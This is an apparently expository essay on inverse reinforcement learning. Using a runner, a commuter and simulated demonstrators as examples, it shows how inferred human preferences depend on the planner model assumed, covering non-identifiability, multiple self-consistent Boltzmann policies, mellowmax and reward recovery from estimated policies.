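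Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out a planner that always returns the person's policy π, even if that planner seems contrived. Suppose we measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out its planner and reward. If we add a line to the program for the true pair that runs the planner on the reward, the program writes out π. It therefore also describes the planner that always returns π, and specifying a reward of zero adds almost nothing to its length. This empty explanation is at most slightly longer than the true one, however complicated the person is, and it may be much shorter.

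At the other extreme, an observer can explain everything as preference and conclude that the smoker who wants to quit smokes because he prefers to. A soft planner with the reward (1/β) log π(a|s) produces exactly π, because the exponentials in each state add up to 1, whose logarithm is 0, so every state has a value of 0 and the Boltzmann rule gives each action its probability under π.

The most troubling alternative flips two signs. Suppose the commuter chooses platform 1 nine times out of ten. Each of these explanations fits:

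| Planner | Reward for platform 1 | Reward for platform 2 | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 2.2 | 1 | 0 | Wants to be early and usually succeeds |
| Anti-rational, β = 2.2 | −1 | 0 | Wants to avoid being early and usually fails |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Wants nothing |

The anti-rational planner makes worse actions more likely, with probabilities proportional to exp(−βQ). Q^π is an average of total rewards, so reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of every Q^π, and the two minus signs cancel:

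exp(−β × (−Q^π)) = exp(βQ^π)

The same is true of Q\* if the anti-rational planner also expects to take the worst action at every later step. The two explanations therefore predict the same behaviour in every state of every possible environment, so no experiment on the commuter's behaviour can distinguish them. The second is only two minus signs longer, but a machine that accepted it would try to make her late.

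### Which assumptions help

Everyday observers don't worry that their friends are trying to fail, because they bring assumptions of their own. Shah and colleagues turned three such assumptions into algorithms:

- **The person plans in the same way in similar situations.** This excludes a planner with a separate, arbitrary rule for each situation, provided that the observer also favours simple planners. It doesn't exclude the anti-rational planner.
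- **The person is close to optimal.** This does exclude the anti-rational planner.
- **The observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks.** The observer can learn the planner from those tasks and apply it to others.

They tested these ideas on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator moving around a 14-by-14 grid with rewards on seven squares. Six of these were an optimal demonstrator, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated one, a short-sighted demonstrator, one that overestimated how predictable its moves were, and one that underestimated this. The other six were noisy versions of the same demonstrators that followed the Boltzmann rule.

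The learned planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated updates of the Q-values. Because its output changes smoothly with its inputs, the observer can hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the network reproduces the behaviour. When the observer knew some rewards, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations and inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others. When the observer knew none, they first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

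To score an inferred reward, they planned optimally for it and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward the plan earned:

| Observer's method | Average of all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator | Naive discounter with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal | 67% | 87% | 9% | 53% |
| Assume Boltzmann | 80% | 74% | 91% | 77% |
| Learn planner from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
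| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86% | 89% | 91% | 76% |
| Learn both, without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

On average, learning the planner works better than assuming one, as long as the observer makes one of the extra assumptions. Without any of them, the inferred rewards are useless. The number in the bottom row is the same for every demonstrator, as we would expect if the rewards contained no information about any of them.

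Yet that method was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. The network had learned to imitate the behaviour without a sensible reward. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a method has inferred what someone wants, and this caution also applies to the results from Wikispeedia and Overcooked.

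The neural network's approximate planning also reduced performance. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning calculation, the observer recovered 98% of the possible reward from the optimal demonstrator, against 87% to 89% for the learned planners. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Their 2019 study used a network design from 2016, and a better network might well reverse this conclusion, but the method would still need the extra assumptions.

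Those assumptions are also less safe for real people than for simulated ones. Assuming that people are close to optimal can lead to a serious, lasting weakness being treated as a preference. If a man smokes every day but wants to quit, his behavior is much closer to optimal for someone who likes smoking. Known rewards are easiest to get in games, where the rules define the score, but Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so someone who plans badly in Overcooked may plan well at work.

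Zandonati and colleagues rely on another assumption, about which aims are plausible. Their vision-language model generates tasks a person might set, like sorting blocks into bowls of the same colour, and is unlikely to generate failure as the demonstrator's goal. This builds common sense about people into the prior, which helps only to the extent that the demonstrator's aims are ordinary.

### People who are still learning

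Even Laidlaw and Dragan's model assumes that each person's policy stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its example is someone who tries many kinds of film before learning that they like thrillers. Their early choices reflect exploration more than taste, so an observer who treats all their choices alike will misjudge them.

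How much the observer can infer about the person's preferences depends on how the person learns. If the person's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best one, shrinks towards zero, the observer can do almost as well as the person by assuming that the latest choice is the best. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that in this case no method can reliably find out how much the person values each option. Someone who has settled on thrillers would behave the same way whether they found comedies slightly worse or unbearable.

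If the person instead keeps choosing by the Boltzmann rule as their reward estimates improve, the observer can infer the gaps between rewards from how often the person picks the worse options. The observer estimates the gap between two options by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their counts and dividing by β, so nine thrillers for every comedy imply a gap of (log 9)/β. The early, uninformed choices affect this estimate less as the record grows. The observer must know β, since the same record implies a gap of 2.2 at β = 1 and 0.22 at β = 10.

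## When the self-consistent policy is not unique

The self-consistent planner has exactly one policy when there is a last choice to work back from. If a person can keep returning to the same state, the same reward and β may allow several self-consistent policies. To calculate how probable some behaviour is under that reward, an observer then has to decide which of these policies the person follows.

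### One more lap

The smallest example has a single state. A runner has finished a lap and can run another or stop. Another lap gives a reward of r and brings her back to the same decision, while stopping gives 0 and ends the session.

Let p be the probability that she runs another lap, and Q the value of doing so. After the lap she faces the same choice again, which is worth Q with probability p and 0 otherwise, so Q = r + γpQ, or Q = r/(1 − γp). The Boltzmann rule compares Q with 0, which gives

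p = σ(βr / (1 − γp)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

With γ = 0.99, β = 1 and r = 0.2, this equation has three solutions:

| Probability of another lap | Value of another lap | Average number of laps before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.630 | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| 0.934 | 2.65 | 14 |
| 0.999999998 | 20 | 485 million |

If the runner expects to stop soon, another lap is worth little more than 0.2, so she has only a weak reason to run it and does stop soon. If she expects to keep going, another lap also lets her run all the later ones, so it is worth 20 and she almost never stops. Her tastes, her reliability and the track are the same in every row. A realistic model would let her get tired, but the example isolates a feedback that can also occur in realistic problems.

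The 63% policy is much worse for her, since being at the decision is worth only 0.33 under it and 20 under the near-certain one. But a self-consistent planner takes its later behaviour as given and adjusts only the current choice, so it cannot switch to the better policy.

We can look for a solution by guessing p, computing Q, applying the Boltzmann rule to get a new p, and repeating. Starting from 0.93, this gives 0.926, 0.916, 0.896, 0.855 and so on down to 0.630. Starting from 0.94, it gives 0.947, 0.961, 0.984, 0.9995 and then practically 1. The 93% policy separates the starting points that lead to 0.630 from those that lead to nearly 1, and the procedure finds it only by starting exactly there. The same happens if we update Q instead of p, so an observer who starts from a value of zero arrives at the 63% policy, and one who starts from Q\* arrives at the near-certain one.

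To see when this happens, we can solve the equation for βr:

βr = (1 − γp) log(p/(1 − p))

As p rises from 0.5 towards 1, the logarithm grows and 1 − γp shrinks. If γ is high enough, the product rises, falls and then rises again, so three values of p share the same βr:

| γ | Values of βr with three policies |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | none |
| 0.95 | 0.268 to 0.335 |
| 0.99 | 0.074 to 0.289 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 to 0.279 |

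Below each range, the runner's only self-consistent policy is to stop fairly soon, and above it, the only one is to carry on. The range disappears when γ is below about 0.91.

That threshold depends on how many ways there are to stop. If the runner can choose between twenty different ways home, all worth 0, a γ of about 0.66 is enough to allow more than one self-consistent policy. With γ = 0.9 and βr = 1.2, there are three, in which she runs another lap 17%, 81% or over 99.9% of the time. This is the red bus/blue bus problem again, because adding copies of an option can change the number of self-consistent policies. The optimal-value planner and the soft planner each have only one policy at the track, however many ways home there are.

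### At least one policy

A self-consistent policy always exists. In the runner's case, it is a point where the graph of σ(βr/(1 − γp)) against p meets the diagonal. Because σ is always strictly between 0 and 1, the curve is above the diagonal at p = 0 and below it at p = 1. It therefore meets the diagonal at least once, and an odd number of times unless it touches the diagonal somewhere without crossing.

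In larger problems, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces the drawing. It states that a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. The set of policies is closed, bounded and convex, since each policy is a list of probabilities that add up to 1 in every state, and a mixture of two policies is also a policy. Evaluating a policy and then applying the Boltzmann rule gives a policy, and this function is continuous because small changes in the original policy make small changes in the result. At least one policy is therefore self-consistent.

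*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) gives this proof for quantal response equilibrium, the game-theory version of the same idea, in games where everyone moves once. Eibelshäuser and Poensgen (2019), in *Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium and a Homotopy Method*, proved existence for all finite discounted stochastic games, which include our case, a game with one player. Models of several agents now use the same circular definition, in which each agent's values depend on every agent's noisy policy. *EvoQRE* (2026) applies it to simulated traffic, and *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes it among the equilibria that an observer of several agents might assume.

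Uniqueness is harder to prove. *Last-Iterate Convergence* proves it for a class of zero-sum games by comparing two equilibria, p and q. Under the Boltzmann rule, differences between a player's log probabilities in p and q reflect differences in payoffs. If we weight both kinds of difference by p − q and add them up over all the players, the log-probability total is positive unless p and q are the same. The payoff total is zero because one player's gain in a zero-sum game is another's loss. The two equilibria must therefore be identical.

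The runner's present and later selves all want the same thing, the opposite of a zero-sum game, and each has more reason to continue if the others are likely to. *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021) notes that the conditions for a unique equilibrium in general games still have not been fully studied. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) proves uniqueness for one-shot games, but for a different model where players are also risk-averse.

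### How an average can magnify a difference

The proof that Q\* is unique relied on the fact that taking a maximum can't increase the difference between two guesses, but the self-consistent planner takes a weighted average, which can increase it.

Let the actions in some state have values x₁, x₂, …, and let v = Σ_i π_i x_i be their average under the Boltzmann probabilities. Raising x_i by a small amount raises v directly, in proportion to π_i, and also shifts probability towards action i and away from the others:

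∂π_i/∂x_i = βπ_i(1 − π_i), and ∂π_j/∂x_i = −βπ_iπ_j for every other action j

Adding the two effects together gives

∂v/∂x_i = π_i + βπ_i x_i − βπ_i Σ_j π_j x_j = π_i(1 + β(x_i − v))

These slopes always add up to 1. If they are all positive, v responds to small changes as an ordinary weighted average would, so changing each value by at most a small amount D changes v by at most D. But the slope is negative for any action whose value is more than 1/β below average. The positive slopes then add up to more than 1, so v rises by more than D if the values of actions with positive slopes rise by D and those of actions with negative slopes fall by D.

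The ledge has such an action. At β = 0.1, falling is worth −10, which is 17.6 below the average, so its slope is −0.09 and the slope for stepping on is 1.09. The negative slope is why a mattress under the ledge made the ledge less attractive. The same property can therefore also give the self-consistent planner several policies. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (Song, Parr and Carin, 2018) reports that Michael Littman showed by a counterexample in 1996 that this update need not bring two guesses closer together.

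The policy is still unique if discounting more than offsets the magnification. Let L be the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the slopes. If γL is below 1, each update brings any two guesses at the Q-values closer together, so there can't be two solutions. With two actions in each state, L is at most about 1.2 for any β, so the policy is unique if γ is below 0.83.

For any number of actions, ignoring the signs gives a total of at most

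Σ_i π_i(1 + β|x_i − v|) ≤ 1 + βD/2

where D is now the gap between the best and worst actions. The last step holds because values that span a range of D can't differ from their own average by more than D/2 on average. Q-values can't span more than (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ), where Rmax and Rmin are the largest and smallest rewards and the end of a problem counts as a reward of 0 forever. Putting this into the condition that γL is below 1 gives a test that needs no planning at all:

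β(Rmax − Rmin) < 2(1 − γ)²/γ

Any problem that passes the test has exactly one self-consistent policy, but the test is very conservative. With γ = 0.99, the runner's problem passes only if βr is below 0.0002, although it has a single self-consistent policy until βr reaches 0.074. With γ = 0.9, it fails at any βr above 0.022, even though it never has more than one self-consistent policy.

Perkins and Precup proved a more general result of the same kind in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*. They allowed approximate Q-values and any rule for choosing actions, in problems where the agent can get from every state to every other. If the choice probabilities don't react too strongly to changes in the Q-values, repeatedly evaluating and improving any initial policy leads to the same final policy. The Boltzmann rule meets this condition when β is low enough, but the theorem doesn't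 specify how low because that depends on the problem.

A high β can help too. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*, proved that repeated Boltzmann updates end up within

log(number of actions) / (β(1 − γ))

of the optimal state values. A self-consistent policy's values don't change under these updates, so all such policies must lie within this distance of the optimum, and they crowd together as β grows. If one action is clearly the best in every state, the bad actions eventually become so rare that the averages hardly magnify anything, and only one policy is left. The difficulty is therefore confined to people who are neither very erratic nor very reliable. For the runner with r = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, it arises when β is between 0.37 and 1.44.

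### How often it happens

Asadi and Littman published a decision process with two distinct fixed points, which they believed was the first such example. It has two states, one of them terminal, and two actions, with γ = 0.98. The two fixed points exist over a range of β that includes 16.55, the value they studied most closely. Only one state involves a choice, so the crossing argument applies, and there should also be an unstable solution between the two. They observed that updates progressed extremely slowly in that region, as we would expect near such a point.

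They ran SARSA on this problem at β = 16.55. SARSA is a learning algorithm that, after each step, moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next action it takes. The estimates never settled because random variation in the updates kept moving them from one fixed point to the other.

Asadi and Littman also generated 200 decision processes at random and applied repeated Boltzmann updates to each:

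| Update | Did not finish in 1,000 rounds | More than one fixed point | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann average | 8 | 3 | 232 |
| Mellowmax | 0 | 0 | 201 |

Three in 200 is a low rate, although it may be an underestimate because a search can miss solutions. It is also a poor guide to the problems that people face. The runner's feedback is strong because one action leads back to the same decision and the other ends the process. A random process seldom has this structure, but many human decisions do, such as whether to keep studying, stay in a job or stick to a diet.

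Experience with artificial agents has been reassuring. Song and colleagues replaced the maximum with a Boltzmann average in a standard algorithm for learning Atari games and got higher scores on all six games they tried. They also proved that the Q-values stay within a bounded distance of Q\* even when the updates never converge. These results are less reassuring for inverse reinforcement learning, because an observer needs the particular policy that the person follows, not just any policy that scores well.

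### A likelihood with several values

If three policies are self-consistent under a reward R, the likelihood P(behaviour | R) has no definite value until the observer picks one. Suppose the runner does five more laps and then stops. With r = 0.2 and β held fixed, the probability of this behaviour is 0.037 under the 63% policy, 0.047 under the 93% policy and 0.000000002 under the near-certain one.

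The inferred reward can therefore depend on a detail of the software. Suppose that over many sessions the runner does 14 laps for every time she stops, so that she continues 93% of the time. Two observers both know that γ = 0.99 and β = 1, and each looks for the value of r that fits best:

| Where the observer starts computing | Closest policy | Inferred r |
|---|---|---|
| Values of zero | Continue 79% of the time | 0.289 |
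| Optimal values | Continue 99.8% of the time | 0.074 |

One estimate is about four times the other, and neither policy fits her behaviour well. At r = 0.2, the 93% policy fits almost perfectly, but both observers miss this value because their calculations never reach that policy. As r rises past 0.289, the policy computed from zero jumps from 79% to almost 100%. As r falls past 0.074, the policy computed from the optimal values drops from 99.8% to 54%.

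If a runner forms her expectations from experience and then adjusts her behaviour, any small disturbance will move her away from the 93% policy. We might therefore defend the two observers by arguing that no real runner would follow it. But then a self-consistent planner with β = 1 can't describe someone who continues 93% of the time, and the observer should reconsider β or the planner.

#### A sampler with a memory

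Cundy and Filan acknowledge in a footnote that their planner might have several policies, and add that they noticed no problems in practice. This is some reassurance, but value iteration returns only one policy per run, so a second would go unnoticed unless they ran it again from different starting values. Their tasks also fail the test for uniqueness. In the Wikipedia game, β was 0.4 and the rewards ranged from −1 to 20, so the left-hand side of the test is 8.4, while the limit for γ = 0.9 is 0.022. Because the test is so conservative, failing it doesn't show that a second policy exists.

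A more specific risk is that their procedure for the simulated taxi driver could score the same reward by different policies, depending on which rewards the sampler had accepted before. The procedure is a version of PolicyWalk that saves time by starting each value iteration from the values of the last accepted reward. In the runner's problem, a sampler that moved up to r = 0.2 in small steps from 0.05 would start with low values and score r = 0.2 by the 63% policy. One that moved down from 0.35 would start with high values and score it by the near-certain policy.

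If a reward's score depends on the route the search takes to it, PolicyWalk is not guaranteed to visit rewards in proportion to their probability. This is an inference from the published procedure, and Cundy and Filan report no such case. In the Wikipedia experiment, they computed the values for every possible target in advance, so the search order couldn't have affected the results.

A simple precaution is to start every value iteration from the same values. This is somewhat slower but gives each reward one score, as long as the updates converge. Rerunning a few of the calculations from Q\* would then show whether the starting point matters.

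### Choosing one policy

#### Giving the problem an end

A finite horizon is perhaps the most natural remedy, because people don't live forever and backward induction then gives a unique policy. If the runner can do only a fixed number of laps, she takes the last available lap 55% of the time. With ten choices left she continues 62.6% of the time, and with a thousand or a million left, 63%. A long horizon therefore gives the same policy as starting the updates from zero.

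The selection depends on what happens at the end. Suppose the runner gets a prize for finishing a million-lap session. If the prize is worth 2, it makes no difference at the start, and she still continues 63% of the time. If it is worth 3, she is almost certain to continue from the first lap, although discounting makes a prize a million laps away worth practically nothing. The prize makes her reliable on the last few laps, which makes the laps before them more worthwhile, and so on back to the start. The threshold is a prize worth 2.47, which is the value of being at the decision under the 93% policy.

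This is a strange prediction about people, and it means that a horizon lets the observer identify a single self-consistent policy only if the observer knows roughly what the person expects at the end. In many tasks the observer knows this. For example, a game of Wikispeedia ends at the target page, and a player who gives up gets nothing.

#### Following the solution up from β = 0

Game theorists often select an equilibrium by starting at β = 0, where there is only one. The solution changes gradually as β increases, so software can follow it. Eibelshäuser and Poensgen proved that in every finite discounted stochastic game, a path leads from the solution at β = 0 to a single equilibrium of the game without noise. They propose following this path both to compute an equilibrium and to choose one. sGameSolver's *Computing QRE for multiple lambdas* describes software that follows such a path and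 can stop at any chosen β, as an observer with a particular β would need.

For the runner with r = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the path looks like this:

| Part of the path | β | Probability of another lap |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 0 to 1.44 | 50% to 79% |
| Backwards | 1.44 down to 0.37 | 79% to 99.8% |
| Forwards again | 0.37 upwards | 99.8% to 100% |

The path doubles back, so it passes β = 1 three times, once at each of the three policies. An observer needs a further rule to choose between them, such as taking the policy at the first pass, which is the 63% one. The same kind of fold occurs in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) draws the game's equilibria as a surface above the players' noise levels.

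Taking the first pass has some psychological appeal because it gives the policy that someone would reach by starting from random choices and slowly becoming more reliable. But the policy still jumps, here from 79% to almost 100% when β passes 1.44. The rule also favours whichever action looks better when everyone else is choosing at random. sGameSolver's example is a stag hunt, in which two players get 10 each if they both hunt the stag and 5 each if they both hunt hares. A player who hunts the stag alone gets 1, while the other gets 8. Against a partner who chooses at random, the stag is worth 5.5 and the hare 6.5, so the rule selects the equilibrium in which both players hunt hares. An observer who used this rule would misread two friends who have hunted stags together for years, because they would follow a different equilibrium.

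The friends suggest that the person's history should decide. Tang and Agrawal (2018), in *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning*, show how this works for some artificial learners. A common training method adjusts a policy towards higher reward, with a small push towards varied choices in the states the agent currently visits. It ignores how changing the policy would affect the variety of choices in later states. Tang and Agrawal prove that this method stops changing a policy exactly when the policy is self-consistent. In the runner's problem, a learner that began by choosing at random would reach the 63% policy, and one that began above 93.4% would reach the near-certain one. An observer who knows how somebody learned a task can use that knowledge to choose between policies, but observers seldom have it for people.

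#### Averaging over the solutions

A Bayesian might prefer not to choose. If a reward allows policies π₁, π₂ and so on, the observer can give each one a weight w_k and use

P(behaviour | R) = Σ_k w_k P(behaviour | π_k)

This treats the choice of policy as one more unknown. With equal weights and plenty of data, it recovers r = 0.2 for the runner who continues 93% of the time, because the observer now considers the policy that fits her.

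The drawback is that the observer has to find every solution. With one unknown probability, the observer can draw the curve and count the crossings, but nobody can do that in a problem with 500 states, such as Cundy and Filan's taxi example. Repeated updates from many starting points will find the stable policies and miss the unstable ones. The weights are also a problem, because equal weights for the runner's three policies mean that a third of runners with her tastes would do hundreds of millions of laps.

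#### Changing the average

The remaining approach is to alter the planner so that it has only one policy. Pan and colleagues did this for artificial agents by steadily raising β during value iteration. Their updates always converge, but to the optimal values. An observer who adopted this method would be using the optimal-value planner again and would lose the foresight that made the self-consistent planner attractive.

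Asadi and Littman proposed mellowmax, the formula that also came out of the limited-thinking account of noisy choice. It keeps some of that foresight and replaces the Boltzmann average of n values with

m = (1/ω) log( (1/n) Σ_i exp(ωx_i) )

where ω plays a similar part to β. As ω grows, m approaches the largest value, and as ω approaches 0, it approaches the plain average. The slope of m with respect to x_i is exp(ωx_i)/Σ_j exp(ωx_j). These slopes add up to 1, like those of the Boltzmann average, but none of them can be negative. Mellowmax therefore never magnifies a difference. With γ below 1, repeated updates lead to the same values from any start.

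A value alone doesn't tell us how the person acts. Asadi and Littman choose the most spread-out policy whose average value is exactly m, and this is a Boltzmann policy with a different β in each state. The right β is the only solution of

Σ_i (x_i − m) exp(β(x_i − m)) = 0

which just says that the weighted average of the values equals m. The person still foresees their own noise correctly, because m is the average reward they will really get. What changes is that their reliability now varies from state to state.

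When the options are close in value, β is about half of ω. With ω = 2, the runner continues 63% of the time at r = 0.2, much as before. Her rate rises to 73% at r = 0.3 and 94% at r = 0.4, without a jump. An observer can now find a reward that explains any rate of continuing, including the 93% that was a problem earlier.

Mellowmax also removes the odd results in the ledge example. With ω = 0.1, making the drop ten times worse lowers the ledge's value from 4.3 to 3.1, and the chance that the walker takes the risky path falls from 45% to 44% instead of rising.

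The drawback is a less tidy account of mistakes. When one option is far better than another, the average loss from choosing noisily approaches (log 2)/ω instead of shrinking to zero, so β has to fall as the stakes rise. Under this model, people still make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but the difference is smaller than the Boltzmann rule predicts. This may be an improvement, since players in the centipede game were less precise at high payoffs than the Boltzmann rule implies.

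The observer also has to solve an equation for β in every state. Song and colleagues considered this too computationally demanding for their Atari experiments and used mellowmax only to compute values. Asadi and Littman suggested that mellowmax could be a more stable choice for inverse reinforcement learning, but they tested it only on artificial agents, so it is still unknown whether people's reliability varies in this way.

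## One behaviour, three inferred rewards

An observer who watches the runner for long enough can learn her policy by counting her choices, without having to compute it. The observer must then infer a reward from that policy, and the result depends heavily on which planner the observer assumes.

Suppose she runs another lap 63% of the time, with γ = 0.99 and β = 1, and stopping still gives 0 and ends the session. Under all three planners, the log odds of her choice then give the Q-value of another lap:

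log(0.63/0.37) = 0.532

The planners differ in how much of this value comes from the lap itself and how much from being back at the decision afterwards. If V is the value of being at the decision, the reward for a lap is r = 0.532 − 0.99V:

- **Optimal-value planner.** The best choice at the decision is another lap, so V = 0.532 and r = 0.532 − 0.527 = 0.005.
- **Self-consistent planner.** She expects to continue 63% of the time, so V = 0.63 × 0.532 = 0.335 and r = 0.532 − 0.332 = 0.200.
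- **Soft planner.** V = log(exp(0.532) + exp(0)) = 0.994, so r = 0.532 − 0.984 = −0.452.

An optimal-value runner values each lap as if she would never stop, so even a reward of 0.005 per lap adds up to 0.532. A self-consistent runner expects to stop after a lap or two, so each lap must have a higher reward to explain the same behaviour. A soft runner dislikes laps, but she runs them because she values being able to choose again whether to continue.

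Now suppose an assistant takes over the decision and maximises her total discounted reward:

| Planner the observer assumed | Reward per lap | Total for running forever | Total for stopping | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal-value | 0.005 | 0.53 | 0 | Run forever |
| Self-consistent | 0.200 | 20 | 0 | Run forever |
| Soft | −0.452 | −45 | 0 | Stop |

The soft row leaves out the entropy bonus. If the bonus represents private reasons that the runner sees and the assistant doesn't, being at the decision is worth 0.994 to her when she chooses for herself. Stopping her would then be better than making her run, but letting her choose would be better still.

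The disagreement isn't peculiar to 63%:

| She continues | Optimal-value | Self-consistent | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.847 | −0.596 | −1.200 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.686 |
| 63% | 0.005 | 0.200 | −0.452 |
| 90% | 0.022 | 0.239 | −0.082 |
| 99% | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.036 |

An observer who assumes the soft planner concludes that the runner dislikes laps unless she continues more than about 97% of the time. Under the other two planners, the inferred reward changes sign at 50%. In the self-consistent column, a runner who continues 99% of the time seems to like laps less than one who continues 90% of the time. The first runner expects to run many more laps, so a smaller reward for each is enough to explain her choice.

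### The general rule

The same calculation works for any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Let W(s) be the logarithm of the Boltzmann rule's denominator, divided by β. Taking the logarithm of the rule gives

Q(s,a) = W(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s)

and the reward is what remains after subtracting the value of the future:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

The planners differ only in V. The soft planner sets V(s) = W(s). The self-consistent planner averages the Q-values under π, which gives V(s) = W(s) − (1/β)H(π(s)). The optimal-value planner takes the largest Q-value, which belongs to the most probable action, so V(s) = W(s) + (1/β) log max_a π(a|s).

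Substituting these into the equation for R gives W(s) − γE[W(s′)] in all three cases. This is potential shaping with Φ = −W, and the policy contains no information about W. Up to shaping, the rewards are therefore:

- **Soft:** (1/β) log π(a|s)
- **Self-consistent:** (1/β) log π(a|s) + (γ/β) E[H(π(s′))]
- **Optimal-value:** (1/β) log π(a|s) + (γ/β) E[−log max_a′ π(a′|s′)]

We can check this on the runner. The log probabilities are −0.462 for another lap and −0.994 for stopping. Setting W = 0.994 at the decision makes stopping worth 0 and adds 0.994 − 0.99 × 0.994 = 0.010 to the log probability of a lap, which gives the soft reward of −0.452. The entropy of a 63% to 37% split is 0.659, and adding 0.99 × 0.659 = 0.652 raises the reward to 0.200. For the optimal-value planner, the added term is 0.99 × 0.462 = 0.457, which gives a reward of 0.005. Stopping gets no extra term because no choice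 follows it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that in the soft case, exactly one reward produces the policy for each choice of W. They also count n free values, one for each state. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1.

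Rawat and Rust come close to the self-consistent case by splitting the soft Q-value into the ordinary Q^π of the reward and the expected discounted entropy of later choices. Moving the entropy into the reward leaves the Q-values unchanged and turns a soft planner into a self-consistent one. The rule covering all three planners is derived from the planners' definitions and is not a published theorem.

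A further use of shaping shows what an assistant would do with each reward. It replaces the extra term for the next state with one for the current state:

- **Soft:** (1/β) log π(a|s). Every action has a cost, and rarer actions cost more. The assistant looks for a course on which the person's own choices would be easy to predict.
- **Self-consistent:** (1/β)[log π(a|s) + H(π(s))]. The person's own choices average zero in every state, and the assistant looks for improvements on them.
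- **Optimal-value:** (1/β) log(π(a|s) / max_a′ π(a′|s)). The person's most common action is worth 0 and every other action is worth less. The assistant does whatever the person does most often in each state.

### When the extra terms change the best policy

The extra terms amount to shaping, and so cancel, when the person's actions can't affect the expected discounted total of those terms from then on. This holds for someone who chooses lunch from the same menu every day forever, because whatever they choose, the next day's choice is just as unpredictable. It also holds for a trip with a fixed number of stages if, at each stage, the choice is equally unpredictable on every route. If γ is 0, there are no extra terms.

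They don't cancel when one action leads to less predictable choices than another, and they change the best policy if the difference outweighs the gap in reward. In the runner's case, a lap leads back to an uncertain choice and stopping leads to none.

The commuter's railway gives a different split between the planners. Suppose she takes the direct train on 55% of mornings and the junction route on 45%, and once at the junction she finds platform 1 three times out of four. With β = 1, the direct train has the higher Q-value by log(55/45) = 0.20. The assistant, who never gets on the wrong train, compares the direct train with the junction route through platform 1:

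- Under the optimal-value planner, her value for the junction already assumed platform 1, so the direct train stays ahead by 0.20.
- Under the self-consistent planner, her value for the junction allowed for the wrong platform a quarter of the time. Platform 1 is worth log 3 = 1.10 more than platform 2, so removing the mistakes adds 0.25 × 1.10 × 0.9, or 0.25. The junction route is now ahead by 0.05.
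- Under the soft planner, the junction was worth 0.29 more than platform 1 alone, because it offered a choice. Without this, the junction route loses 0.26 after discounting, and the direct train is ahead by 0.46.

The assistant therefore sends her by the junction only if the observer assumed that she allows for her own mistakes. In the runner example, the soft planner gave a different result from the other two. For actions that lead to unpredictable choices, the self-consistent planner adds the most to the inferred reward and the soft planner adds nothing. This order never reverses, because entropy is never smaller than −log of the largest probability.

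### Several policies but one reward

At r = 0.2, the self-consistent runner had three possible policies, but inferring the reward from any one of them is unambiguous. Computing r = (1 − γp) log(p/(1 − p)) for each policy gives 0.2. Once the policy is known, Q^π comes from linear equations with exactly one solution, so the observer doesn't have to choose between solutions.

This helps with the runner who does 14 laps for every time she stops, whose reward two observers misjudged when they searched for the best fit. Working backwards from her behaviour takes one line:

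r = (1 − 0.99 × 14/15) × log 14 = 0.201

A fully known policy therefore determines its reward up to shaping, provided that the observer knows β, γ and the transition probabilities. But the same reward may again allow more than one policy on a different track, so the observer may not be able to predict what she will do there.

### Estimating the policy first

Economists have worked backwards from estimated policies since 1993, when Hotz and Miller published a two-step method for the soft planner. To avoid solving a planning problem for every candidate reward, they estimated the policy directly from the data and used it to value the future. In the version that Rawat and Rust describe, the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

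1. Estimate π from how often people take each action in each state.
2. For each action, compute the expected discounted total of every feature if the person takes that action and then follows π.
3. Compute the expected discounted entropy of the later choices in the same way.
4. Find the feature weights for which the Boltzmann rule, applied to the weighted totals plus the entropy term, fits the recorded choices best.

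For steps 2 and 3, the observer only has to solve linear equations, and only once. A self-consistent version would leave out step 3, since that planner gets no bonus. For the runner, the only feature is the number of laps. Choosing another lap leads to an expected discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.63) = 2.66 laps, so without step 3 the inferred reward per lap is 0.532/2.66 = 0.200. With step 3, the later entropy is worth 1.73, which leaves 0.532 − 1.73 = −1.20 to attribute to the laps, or −0.452 per lap.

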